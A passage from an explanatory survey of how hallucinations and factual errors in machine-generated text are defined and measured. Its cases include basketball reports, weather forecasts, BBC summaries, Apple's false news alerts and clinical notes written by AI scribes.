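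The ESA data include translations that are accurate but in the wrong variety of a language. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of the 2025 translations into Egyptian Arabic were really in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators gave these a score of zero, as instructed. Four LLM judges had the same instructions but gave them high scores, apparently because the meaning was right. Those scores were defensible as a measure of truthfulness alone, but an Egyptian client who had paid for colloquial dialogue would still have rejected the translations.

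## A basketball report written from game statistics

Unlike a translator, a sports writer has to leave out most of the source. The box score for one basketball game lists points, rebounds, assists and other statistics for every player. That makes hundreds of numbers, and nobody would want to read a report that included them all. Writing the report is data-to-text generation, like describing the restaurant, but the facts haven't been chosen in advance, so the system also has to choose them. Researchers call this content selection.

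In a shorter example, Song and colleagues gave a model the data for an ice hockey game between Sibir Novosibirsk and Severstal Cherepovets. The model reported the teams, the season, the starting time and Severstal's 2–1 win. It left out the scores for each period, which show that Severstal scored the winning goal in the last period. A fan might have liked to know that, but few people would call leaving it out an error. The model also left out the game's identification number, 11386718, which would count as an omission by the standard used for the restaurant.

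In van Deemter's terms, a match report counts as a summary, because it only has to preserve what matters most, such as who won. A system can also select badly by including irrelevant details. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), Kasner and Dušek found that models often mentioned identifiers, timestamps and file names. These details are true, so a check for false statements would not catch them. Kasner and Dušek removed the irrelevant fields from the data by hand.

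The standard is as strict as before for whatever the report does include. Ji and colleagues give the example of a text that puts a team's record at 18–4 when the data list five losses, which is as clear a contradiction as the one in the Norwegian restaurant example.

### Counting the errors in 21 stories

In 2020, Thomson and Reiter tried to find every error in 21 computer-written basketball stories, which averaged 289 words. Three annotators read each story, marked each error, corrected it and assigned it to one of six categories. The counts below come from those stories, but the examples come from a demonstration text about the Memphis Grizzlies' 102–91 win over the Phoenix Suns in November 2014.

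| Category | Example | Errors | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | the Grizzlies lead 59–42 at half-time (they trailed 46–52) | 184 | 124 |
| Name, including places and days | Monday for Wednesday | 105 | 75 |
| Word | "out-scored", for the team that was behind | 80 | 29 |
| Context | a Suns player seems to play for the Grizzlies | 19 | 7 |
| Not checkable | a player's scoring average so far that season | 6 | 1 |
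| Other | – | 3 | 1 |
| No majority for any category | – | 21 | 0 |

That makes 418 errors, or one for every 14 or 15 words. The systems dated from 2017 to 2020. One text in the pilot study described "a commanding Game 1 loss to give the Suns a 118-0 record". Current models don't write like that, so the counts are now of historical interest. Thomson and Reiter thought a publishable sports story should contain less than one error, and preferably no more than 0.1 on average. For reports that help doctors make decisions, they suggested less than 0.001.

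Finding reliable annotators was hard. Thomson and Reiter recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and first tested whether people could find at least 70% of the known errors in a text. Of the 18 people who took the test, ten made no effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed went on to annotate all the stories, at a cost of about $30 a story.

Thomson and Reiter report that the annotators' agreement on the type of error was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, but they calculated this after correcting annotations that broke their guidelines. The most common disagreement was that one of the three annotators had not marked an error at all. This happened for 117 of the 418 errors, and Thomson and Reiter believe the annotator had usually just missed it. On average, each annotator failed to mark about 9% of the errors, even though they were well paid and had passed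 a qualifying test.

How errors are categorized depends partly on convention. If Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, and Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds, then "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" contains either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the reading with fewer errors, which here is the wrong name. That rule doesn't settle cases like "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points", which one can correct by changing only the player or only the team.

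Checking the stories against the real world instead of the data was also more practical, because people who know basketball could use their usual websites without working out what each system had in its input. Under this standard, a guess is an error only if it is false. The demonstration text says that the Suns will play their next game away against the Boston Celtics, although the system had no information about the next game. The Suns actually played at home against the Sacramento Kings, so the sentence has two errors, the venue and the opponent.

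Facts about the real world also change. The text names the venue as the Talking Stick Resort Arena, and Thomson and Reiter correct this to the US Airways Center. Both names refer to the same building, which became the Talking Stick Resort Arena in 2015.

"Not checkable" covers both claims that nobody could verify, such as what a player was worried about, and claims that would take too long to verify, such as a player's average so far that season. The annotators' sources gave figures for single games and whole seasons, so they would have had to add up the games to check that average. A program could do this quickly, so one evaluator may label a claim "not checkable" when another would label it false.

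An existing automatic check extracted facts from a story and looked them up in the data. It found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it could not detect any other kind. Systems had scored above 90% on this check in earlier papers. To help researchers build better checks, the organisers of a competition described in *Generation Challenges* (2021) had 90 stories annotated in the same way and reserved 30 for testing.

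### A true sentence that misleads

The demonstration text contains the passage "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". The first sentence has an ordinary error, because Mike Conley led the Grizzlies with 24 points. If we correct it to "Marc Gasol scored 18 points for the Grizzlies" and leave the second sentence alone, both sentences are true. But Thomas played for the Suns, and most readers will assume that he scored his 15 points for the Grizzlies.

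An evaluator who checks the passage claim by claim could easily miss this. The box score supports both "Gasol scored 18 points for the Grizzlies" and "Thomas scored 15 points", which gives a precision of 2/2. The evaluator catches the error only by writing out what the second sentence conveys in context, that Thomas scored 15 points *for the Grizzlies*. The precision score therefore depends on how much context the evaluator includes in each claim.

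The simplest correction is to add "for the Suns", so Huidrom and colleagues would class the error as an omission. The report may leave out nearly everything in the box score, but it has to name Thomas's team when the previous sentence was about a Grizzlies player. Kasner and Dušek give a similar example about a phone that comes in black, blue and grey. A description need not mention colours, but "available in black color" suggests that black is the only one, so they class it as misleading.

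Reiter counts anything that misleads the reader as a hallucination, and uses the passage about Thomas as an example. It leaves a reader with the same false belief as if the report had named the wrong team for Thomas. The objection that this definition depends on the reader applies here too, since a Suns fan would know which team Thomas played for and so would not be misled.

Readers also differ over what words mean. Annotators in Thomson and Reiter's pilot study disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean two players and others three. A glossary didn't always help, since people who thought they knew the word had no reason to look it up. But this problem arises under any definition of error, because even someone who cares only about literal truth has to decide how many players are in a frontcourt.

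People often disagree even when they only have to judge whether an output is supported. For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting hallucinations, annotators judged translations, paraphrases and definitions against their intended meaning and split on 29–32% of the items.

The passage about Thomas seems to depend less on the reader than the objection suggests. Thomson and Reiter's three main annotators all played or watched basketball regularly, so they may often have known who played for whom, yet they still found 19 context errors by majority vote. A reader can see what a text implies without believing it. An evaluator could also specify the assumed reader in advance, such as someone who knows the rules but didn't see the game. Some disagreement would remain, since the three annotators were unanimous on only seven of the 19 errors.

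### From sports reports to weather and phones

Content selection matters in many other data-to-text tasks. Kasner and Dušek built Quintd, a tool that collects new data from public online services, so that models are unlikely to have seen the data in training. They used it for five tasks: weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for charts of health data, and descriptions of Wikidata entities based on a short list of facts. Crowdworkers found at least one error in 76–86% of the texts by three open 7-billion-parameter models of the time. GPT-4, as a judge, found errors in 89–94%.

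Kasner and Dušek merged wrong numbers, names and words into a single category, "incorrect". They kept "misleading", "not checkable" and "other", but they compared the texts with the data instead of the real world, which changed the meaning of "not checkable". In an example that Song and colleagues gave their judges, a text calls a television actor "Indian" when her nationality isn't in the data. Anyone could look it up, but the claim still counts as not checkable. In Thomson and Reiter's stories, six of the 418 errors were not checkable. In the crowdworkers' annotations for Kasner and Dušek, the share was between 29% and 39% for the three open models. The models and tasks were different too, but the change of standard probably explains much of the increase.

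In August 2026, Song and colleagues published results for newer models on the same five tasks. They used GPT-5.1 to count the errors in each text, and told it to ignore omissions and accept rounded values. The table gives the average number of errors per text.

| Model | Entities | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
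| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on texts by the WebNLG-trained 32B model | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model, but it already made far fewer errors than the systems of 2020. Its 0.37 errors per hockey report would meet Thomson and Reiter's minimum for publication, though not their preferred target. (Hockey is an easier test, because the data are much simpler than a basketball box score.)

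Most of GPT-4.1's errors (0.47 of 0.68 per text in the breakdown by category) were additions that the data neither supported nor contradicted. The figures in the table average 0.57, so the two sets of results don't quite match. Two thirds of the untrained Qwen3 1.7B's errors contradicted the data. If other strong models' errors are also mostly additions, their error counts will depend heavily on whether the evaluator accepts true background knowledge.

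### Why weather reports go wrong

All the Qwen3 models, with and without extra training, made the most errors on weather. Song and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task. The data contain readings at several times of day over five days, each with temperature, pressure, cloud, wind and sometimes rain, and a forecast has to condense them into a few sentences. Input length alone doesn't explain the result, since some health charts were longer than any of the weather data. But a chart contains a single series of numbers, and a caption can cover it reasonably well by giving the first and last values.

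In one example, a trained 1.7B model wrote a forecast for Goulding, Florida, that gives 7.77 °C and moderate rain for 3 January, then 7.46 °C and overcast skies for "the following day". In the data, 7.46 °C and overcast skies are the readings for 6 p.m. on 3 January. By 6 a.m. the next day, the sky is clear and the temperature is 3.52 °C. The model apparently treated the next entry in the list as the next day. The forecast also presents 7.77 °C as the temperature for the whole day, although it is only the noon reading.

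Missing units also cause errors. Kasner and Dušek noticed that models fill in a unit if the data don't give one. Readers would notice a temperature in the wrong unit, but a wind speed of 4 looks plausible in both metres per second and kilometres per hour, even though the first is 3.6 times as fast. Kasner and Dušek therefore added units to the data.

Length may be part of the problem, because a longer text has more room for errors. Qwen3 1.7B had the worst result in the study, 16.66 errors per forecast, after training on WebNLG. Its forecasts then averaged 767 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 126 before training.

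Stronger models may make more errors on other tasks than on weather forecasts. GPT-4.1, for example, made more errors in phone descriptions. Human annotators checked a sample of texts by the best 32B models and found 0.78 errors per weather forecast, 1.06 per phone description and 1.25 per chart caption. The sample had only 12 texts per task, so these differences are uncertain.

### Which errors people agree on

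Three researchers who had worked on the study marked the errors in that sample of 240 texts, 60 from each of four types of system. Song and colleagues measured how closely the three agreed on the number of errors in each text and on the average number for each system. In both columns, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Category | Each text | Each system |
|---|---|---|
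| Incorrect | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The three annotators agreed on incorrect facts well enough to rank the systems. They agreed too little on uncheckable claims to do that, although for single texts their agreement was about the same for both kinds of error. Their agreement on misleading statements was about what guessing would produce. This last result supports the objection to Reiter's definition more than Thomson and Reiter's results do, because these annotators were specialists working from the same written guidelines. But misleading statements were rare in the sample, which makes agreement on them harder to measure.

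Language models are no more consistent. In the 48 weather forecasts among the 240 texts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 passages as not checkable and seven as misleading, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked one as not checkable and 57 as misleading. In Kasner and Dušek's study, crowdworkers marked 2.2% of all words as misleading and GPT-4 marked 1.5%, but the words they both marked made up only 0.1%.

### Checking that accurate texts don't just say less

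Since the judges had ignored omissions, Song and colleagues checked coverage separately. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each text from 1 to 5 for how much of the important content it expressed, ignoring style and repetition. A score of 3 meant roughly 40–70% of that content, and a 5 meant at least 90%. The judges had to treat every fact as important for the entity descriptions, but for the other tasks they had to decide what mattered, with hints such as "teams, score, key stats/events" for hockey.

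The check included four types of system: the small model without extra training, the small model trained on WebNLG, the best small models trained on a larger model's texts, and the best large models. The small models trained on a larger model's texts covered more than the other small models and nearly as much as the large ones. They also made fewer errors than the other small models, and since they covered more, they did not avoid those errors by leaving things out. The check did not include GPT-4.1, so it does not rule out omission as a reason for that model's low error counts.

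A model can make fewer errors while covering less of the data. Song and colleagues trained one version of a 32B model on restaurant descriptions and another on WebNLG. The restaurant version made no errors in its hockey reports, compared with 0.02 per report for the WebNLG version, but its coverage score was 2.56, compared with 3.99. In texts about phones, the restaurant version made 0.39 errors per text, compared with 0.65, and its coverage score was 2.43, compared with 3.23.

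Nobody compared the coverage scores with human judgments. The two judges' agreement was 0.74 for entity descriptions, where every fact counted, but only 0.37 for weather forecasts and 0.28 for hockey reports, where they first had to decide what a reader would want to know.

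## Summarising a news article

A news summary has to follow from the article, but the article doesn't have to follow from the summary. The passage about the Ebola vaccine that Ji and colleagues use also describes how scientists developed the vaccine, and adds that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" is a reasonable summary of all this. In van Deemter's categories the sentence is too weak, and it would be a hopeless translation, but a summary has to leave things out. (What it can safely leave out depends on what its readers will do with it.)

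This test requires the article to entail the summary, but the direction is easy to reverse. Maynez and colleagues write at one point that ideally "a summary should entail the document", which hardly any summary could do, although they describe the test correctly elsewhere. They also point out that a system could pass every time by copying the article's first sentence, because an article always entails its own first sentence. They therefore recommend combining the test with a comparison to a human-written summary.

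People agree that a summary has an error if it gives the wrong year for a vaccine, but they disagree about whether adding a correct detail that the article lacks is also an error.

### Seven types of error in one passage

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) had already used the Ebola passage to illustrate seven types of error.

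| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | the event or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | who or what was involved | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | the time, place or manner | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | what a pronoun refers to | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", after a sentence that mentions no people |
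| Discourse link | the order of events, or cause and effect | scientists show successful trials and then sequence the virus's DNA |
| Out of article | content that the article lacks | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | the sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Pagnoni and colleagues check a summary only against the article, so what they call factuality is faithfulness to the article. This matters most for out-of-article errors, where the summary includes information that the article doesn't. Their example of such an error is probably a true sentence, since China did start trials of a COVID-19 vaccine in March 2020.

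An evaluator who checks claims one at a time could miss the discourse link error, because scientists did take both steps. Coreference errors can mislead in the same way as the basketball report that seemed to put Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team.

Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowdworkers annotate each of 2,250 summaries by systems that are now long out of date. At least one error appeared in 92% of the one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, where out-of-article and entity errors were the most common. Among longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 43% had at least one error, and entity and coreference errors were the most common. Agreement between annotators was 0.58 on whether a sentence had an error and 0.39 on the type of error, where 1 is perfect.

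*FRSUM* (2022) merged three of the seven types (coreference, link and grammar errors) into "other" because they rarely appeared in the summaries of the time.

### What annotators found in BBC summaries

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries contain unsupported details. They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the sentence its journalist wrote to introduce it. They drew 500 articles at random and had four systems write a one-sentence summary of each. Three trained annotators compared the 2,000 summaries and the journalists' 500 sentences with the articles, and marked every unsupported stretch of text as intrinsic or extrinsic.

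The table shows the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators gave at least one word the same label.

| Written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four systems (lowest to highest) | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% | 73.1–79.3% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

By this measure, the journalists did worse than the best system, mostly because of how XSum was made. XSum uses an article's introduction as the summary and the text below it as the whole article, but journalists often put facts in the introduction that they don't repeat below. A system trained on such pairs learns to add facts of its own, like the systems that learned to name a band for every musician.

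Some of the journalists' intrinsic hallucinations are also hard to object to. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president but never states that he holds it, calling him "President Obama" in the summary counts as an intrinsic hallucination.

In a second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to decide whether each unfaithful system-written summary was true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The best system was BERTS2S, which had learned from a large amount of other text before it was trained on XSum. Hallucinations appeared in 73.1% of its summaries, and only 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true.

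Two features of the design probably made true additions look rarer than they were. The annotators judged whole summaries, so a correct "2016" didn't count if the same summary got a name wrong. And a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was. Maynez and colleagues also left the journalists' sentences out of this round because they presumed them to be factual. If they were right, most of the true but unsupported content in the study was in those sentences.

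### Should a summary add true facts?

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) argue in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that researchers should stop treating every detail a summary adds to the article as a fault. In one of their examples, an article about asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The added title and first name are correct, and they help a reader who doesn't follow European politics.

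They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries of BBC articles by BART, a newer system than those of Maynez and colleagues:

| Item | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misuses something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the additions were true, compared with less than a tenth in the earlier study. BART may have known more, but the unit of judgment also changed. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately, so a true title still counted as true when something else in the sentence was false. But they were strict about items they could neither confirm nor refute online, and put these in the "not true" row.

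A reader can't tell a correct addition from a wrong one, because a wrong first name looks just as natural as "Jean-Claude". Cao and colleagues' annotators often had to search Wikipedia or Google to decide, and someone who has to do that for every name gains little from the summary. A reader is also likely to assume that an added job title came from the article, and may cite the article for it. Because titles change, a model that adds them from memory will sometimes give people jobs they no longer have. Juncker, for example, left office in 2019.

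This objection would lose much of its force if a program could remove the false additions before anyone read them. Cao and colleagues tried to build one. For each item e, it compares two probabilities:

- the prior, P(e | the rest of the summary), from a model that hasn't seen the article
- the posterior, P(e | the rest of the summary, the article), from a model that has

If e is false, the article should provide little evidence for it, so the posterior should not be much higher than the prior. The program also checks whether e occurs in the article. It then finds the 20 most similar items that people have labelled and uses their labels to classify e.

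The program judged truth correctly for 91% of the items in the test set, but about 85% of the labelled items were true, so calling every item true would have scored about 85%. The two probabilities added almost nothing to the program's accuracy in judging whether the article supported an item. That accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for simply checking whether the words occurred in the article.

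### A separate label for outside knowledge

An evaluator can give true additions their own label instead of deciding whether they are errors. FaithBench labels a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. It uses "questionable" for cases where the answer "may differ depending on whom you ask", and "unwanted" for plain errors.

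*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first two labels are too subjective to apply consistently. One FaithBench article refers to the Booker Prize's 46th year, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. Every annotator accepted this as consistent with the article, though a reader can't work out the year without knowing when the prize began.

Ding and colleagues judge each summary sentence (s) by entailment, using the article (D) and knowledge of the world (E), rather than by a reader's approval. They took articles and summaries from FaithBench, discarded the old labels, and added summaries by newer models, for a total of 2,044 sentences.

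| Class | Test | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D entails s and states each part of it | the date on which a jet was shot down | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D entails s but leaves part of it unstated | "not the first time", when the article describes an earlier case | 13% |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do | Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times, when the article mentions only his green jackets | 9% |
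| Fabricated | D and E together do not entail s, and D does not contradict it | a golfer's two holes-in-one tied a record, when the record was for all players that day | 12% |
| Contradicting | D entails that s is false | a fighter's eighth title defence, when it was his opponent's | about 3% |

The remaining sentences contained no facts or, in less than 1% of cases, had two readings that belonged in different classes.

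Sentences in the "out-dependent" class vary widely. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, so the sentence about Nicklaus only interprets the article. But by the definition, "Paris is the capital of France" would also be out-dependent in a summary about golf, because E alone entails it.

The definitions also require that D and E never contradict each other. Ding and colleagues assume this, but articles contain mistakes. The Ebola passage, taken literally, gives the wrong date for the first outbreak, so D and E contradict each other. Together they therefore entail every sentence, and nothing in a summary of that passage could count as fabricated. Human annotators would ignore the problem, which is probably what happened.

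The extra class greatly affects the results. In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted the article, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its error rate is therefore 6% for someone who accepts true background knowledge and up to 22% for someone who doesn't. The models were told to stick to the passage, which is a reason to prefer the higher figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had the fewest fabricated or contradictory sentences (3%), and the small Qwen3 8B had the most (32%).

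Automatic detectors varied widely in how many errors they caught, even among the plain ones. GPT-5 caught 71% of the plain errors. DeepSeek-V3 caught only 21%, although 90% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. MiniCheck, a model trained for this kind of checking, caught 26%. All the language models used as judges missed most of the out-dependent sentences, usually by calling them faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the judges relied on their own knowledge without recognising it. A judge with background knowledge of green jackets may miss that the article doesn't explain them.

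### Plausible inferences

Sometimes the model adds a conclusion that the article makes likely but doesn't guarantee, rather than a stored fact or a misreading. For example, the Ebola passage puts the vaccine's approval five years after the outbreak, and a model might write that the vaccine took five years to develop.

Recent instructions for evaluators would treat this sentence quite differently:

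- *Averaging Bias* (2026) has a judge accept only what the article directly supports or "trivially" entails, and reject a sentence when in doubt. It would reject this one.
- *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) accepts "reasonable implications" and "appropriate generalizations", so an annotator might well let it pass. However, the same rule requires the original meaning to support them explicitly, which leaves it unclear what counts as an implication.
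- *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), which covers summaries of meetings, has a category of ambiguity for conclusions that combine something in the source with an unstated common-sense premise. The premise here would be that work on the vaccine began with the outbreak.
- Ding and colleagues would look up the history. Canadian scientists were working on the vaccine in the early 2000s, so the sentence is false and they would call it fabricated.

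Only the last verdict depends on what really happened. If work had begun in 2014, Ding and colleagues would have called the sentence out-dependent, and the other evaluators would have had no reason to change their verdicts.

The more lenient instructions also allow a summary to replace a broad term with a more specific one, as long as it keeps the original information. This condition is strange because a more specific term always adds information, as "poodle" does to "dog". An annotator of translations could mark the same change as an error.

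### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, which sells tools for finding and correcting hallucinations, publishes a widely cited ranking of models by how often their summaries contain one. In late 2025 it replaced its original set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new set includes legal, medical and financial texts and technical manuals as well as news.

The new prompt settles the dispute about additions in advance by restricting the model to the passage: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Under that instruction, "Jean-Claude" and the five-year vaccine are both errors.

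Vectara's own detection model scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that are hallucinated, excluding articles it declined to summarise. Vectara also reports the share of articles each model summarised, so that a model can't improve its ranking unnoticed by refusing the difficult ones.

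At launch, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, which was new and much more capable, had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The models that reason at length did badly, possibly because they draw more conclusions from what they read and add more of what they know. The rates don't separate true additions from false ones, so they can't confirm this explanation, and 13.6% is not the share of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries that would misinform a reader.

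Rates from different studies are also hard to compare because the units differ. Ding and colleagues counted sentences, and their summaries had about five each. If 6% of sentences are wrong and the errors occur independently, about 27% of five-sentence summaries will contain at least one wrong sentence. Rates also depend on the test and the judge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes a language model that judges summaries with the help of human-labelled errors. The poster lists rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B.

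### Apple's news notifications

In December 2024 Apple released a feature worldwide that condensed phone notifications, including news alerts, into a line or two. According to Willison (2024), a software developer, a small model with about 3 billion parameters appeared to write these summaries on the phone. Within days, iPhone users saw a summary under the BBC's logo stating that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. He was alive in a Pennsylvania prison (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*, 2024).

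Willison also mentions a summary of a New York Times headline, and Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts that carried the BBC's logo. The last column gives the most likely error type in Pagnoni and colleagues' scheme.

| Notification | The facts | Likely type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Netanyahu arrested" | the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest | predicate |
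| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | he was accused of shooting someone else | entity, if the story was about that killing |
| Luke Littler has won the world darts final | nobody had played the final yet | entity, if the story was about an earlier match; predicate, if it looked ahead to the final |
| Rafael Nadal has come out as gay | he had not | entity, if the story was about another player; otherwise out of article |

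Only the first row has a known source. A warrant neither guarantees an arrest nor rules one out, so the error is extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition. Maynez and colleagues would call it intrinsic because the model built it from material in the headline. Ding and colleagues would call it fabricated.

The other three notifications were false, but nobody can be sure how they differed from the original text without seeing it. The BBC didn't publish the text behind the Mangione alert, according to a press report reposted by techyes (2024). The same alert correctly summarised two other stories, about Syria and South Korea, so a reader who knew those stories would have had some reason to trust the Mangione item too.

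The report also describes a model that summarised the private message "that hike almost killed me" as "attempted suicide". The model took an exaggeration literally and added an intention.

Littler won the final soon afterwards, so anyone who checked the alert against the facts a week later, without looking at its date, would have found it true. But no honest report written before the match could have supported it. A claim that a system adds to a summary can turn out to be true by luck, which is a reason to be careful about giving the system credit for it.

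Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted them kept off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. That standard is far stricter than any model on Vectara's leaderboard met. For other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics and added a warning that they might contain mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. Accurate and inaccurate summaries both appear in italics, so a reader still has to open the original to check whether a summary is accurate.

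## Summarising a medical consultation

After seeing a patient, a doctor writes a note that records the symptoms, the findings and the plan. Software called an AI scribe can now draft the note from a recording of the conversation, for the doctor to correct and sign. As a summary, the note has to leave things out. But doctors who never heard the conversation will use it to treat the patient, so an omission can do more harm than one in a news summary.

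Van Deemter writes that his second requirement, that the output entail the input, needs "nontrivial modification" for summaries, but he doesn't specify the modification. To count omissions, an evaluator first has to decide which facts the note needed to include.

### Weighting recall by importance

A simple modification is to give each fact in the source a weight, which is higher the more the fact matters. Recall then becomes

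weighted recall = total weight of the facts that the summary expresses / total weight of all facts in the source

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary recall.

In *Consultation Checklists*, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) base the weights on a clinician's judgement. The clinician listens to a recording of the consultation, lists every fact in it and classes each one as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. A fact is critical if leaving it out or getting it wrong may lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment later. It is non-critical if a complete note should contain it but its absence won't affect the patient's care. All other facts are irrelevant, such as the death of a pet when the patient has a chest infection. Savkov and colleagues calculate recall once over the whole list and once over the critical facts alone.

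Suppose a patient mentions a three-day headache, no neck stiffness, a penicillin allergy, living with housemates, and trouble parking. The first three are critical, the housemates are non-critical, and the parking is irrelevant. The last column below uses illustrative weights of 5, 1 and 0 for the three classes.

| The note leaves out | Ordinary recall | Recall of critical facts | Weighted recall |
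|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5/5 | 3/3 | 16/16 = 1.00 |
| the allergy | 4/5 | 2/3 | 11/16 = 0.69 |
| the housemates | 4/5 | 3/3 | 15/16 = 0.94 |
| the parking | 4/5 | 3/3 | 16/16 = 1.00 |

Ordinary recall is the same whether a note omits the allergy or the remark about parking. Weighted recall distinguishes the two, but a note that repeats the entire conversation still gets full marks for both weighted recall and precision. An evaluator who wants a summary must therefore also limit length or penalise clutter. The weights must be set for each consultation rather than for a whole subject. For example, the remark about parking would matter a great deal if the patient had to stop for breath on the way from a distant parking space.

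Omitting an allergy from a summary is a different error from recording that the patient has none. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in a test on simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded an allergy to prawns as "nil known". A missing entry might prompt a doctor to ask about allergies, but a doctor who reads "nil known" has no reason to ask.

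### Critical and non-critical errors

In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues had five family doctors listen to 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. For every consultation, each doctor corrected five notes, four written by language models and one by the consulting doctor, without knowing that a doctor had written one. They also listed the incorrect statements and omissions, and marked an error as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability.

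The generated notes had an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. The models are long out of date, so the figures for the doctors' own notes are now more interesting. Those notes had an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions, and were about five sentences shorter than the generated ones.

Agreement between evaluators, where 1 is perfect, was 0.541 on the number of incorrect statements and only 0.374 on the number of omissions. Evaluators who counted the same number of errors had not necessarily found the same ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the words evaluators picked out was 0.431 for incorrect statements and 0.268 for omissions. Moramarco and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to mistakes in a difficult task and partly to style, since some doctors write down nearly everything and others only the most important facts. Their definition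 of an omission allowed for both styles, because it covered medical facts that "should be recorded" and each evaluator had to decide which those were.

Reiter, who worked on the study, uses it to explain why the severity of an error matters. If a summary wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient could get the wrong treatment. Wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting will probably make no difference. Each summary contains one false claim, so both errors count equally against precision.

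One of the doctors' own notes had an error much like the second. The patient had diarrhoea, and the note recorded that his wife and children were also unwell with vomiting, when only one child had vomited. The clinician who supervised the study judged this error non-critical. That is probably right, but the same note mentions a Chinese takeaway four days earlier, and the number of people ill might matter to a doctor considering whether the whole family had food poisoning.

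The checklists were a response to the low agreement. Three clinicians used them to judge 20 generated notes. They agreed fairly well on whether a listed fact was in the note (0.739). Agreement was 0.672 on whether a statement in the note was correct and lower on how important a statement was (0.522, and only 0.387 for one pair of clinicians).

The list also takes about an hour to write for a ten-minute consultation, and its contents depend on who writes it. When two clinicians listed the facts in the same ten consultations, the second clinician's lists included 94% of the facts in the first's, but the first's included only 78% of the facts in the second's.

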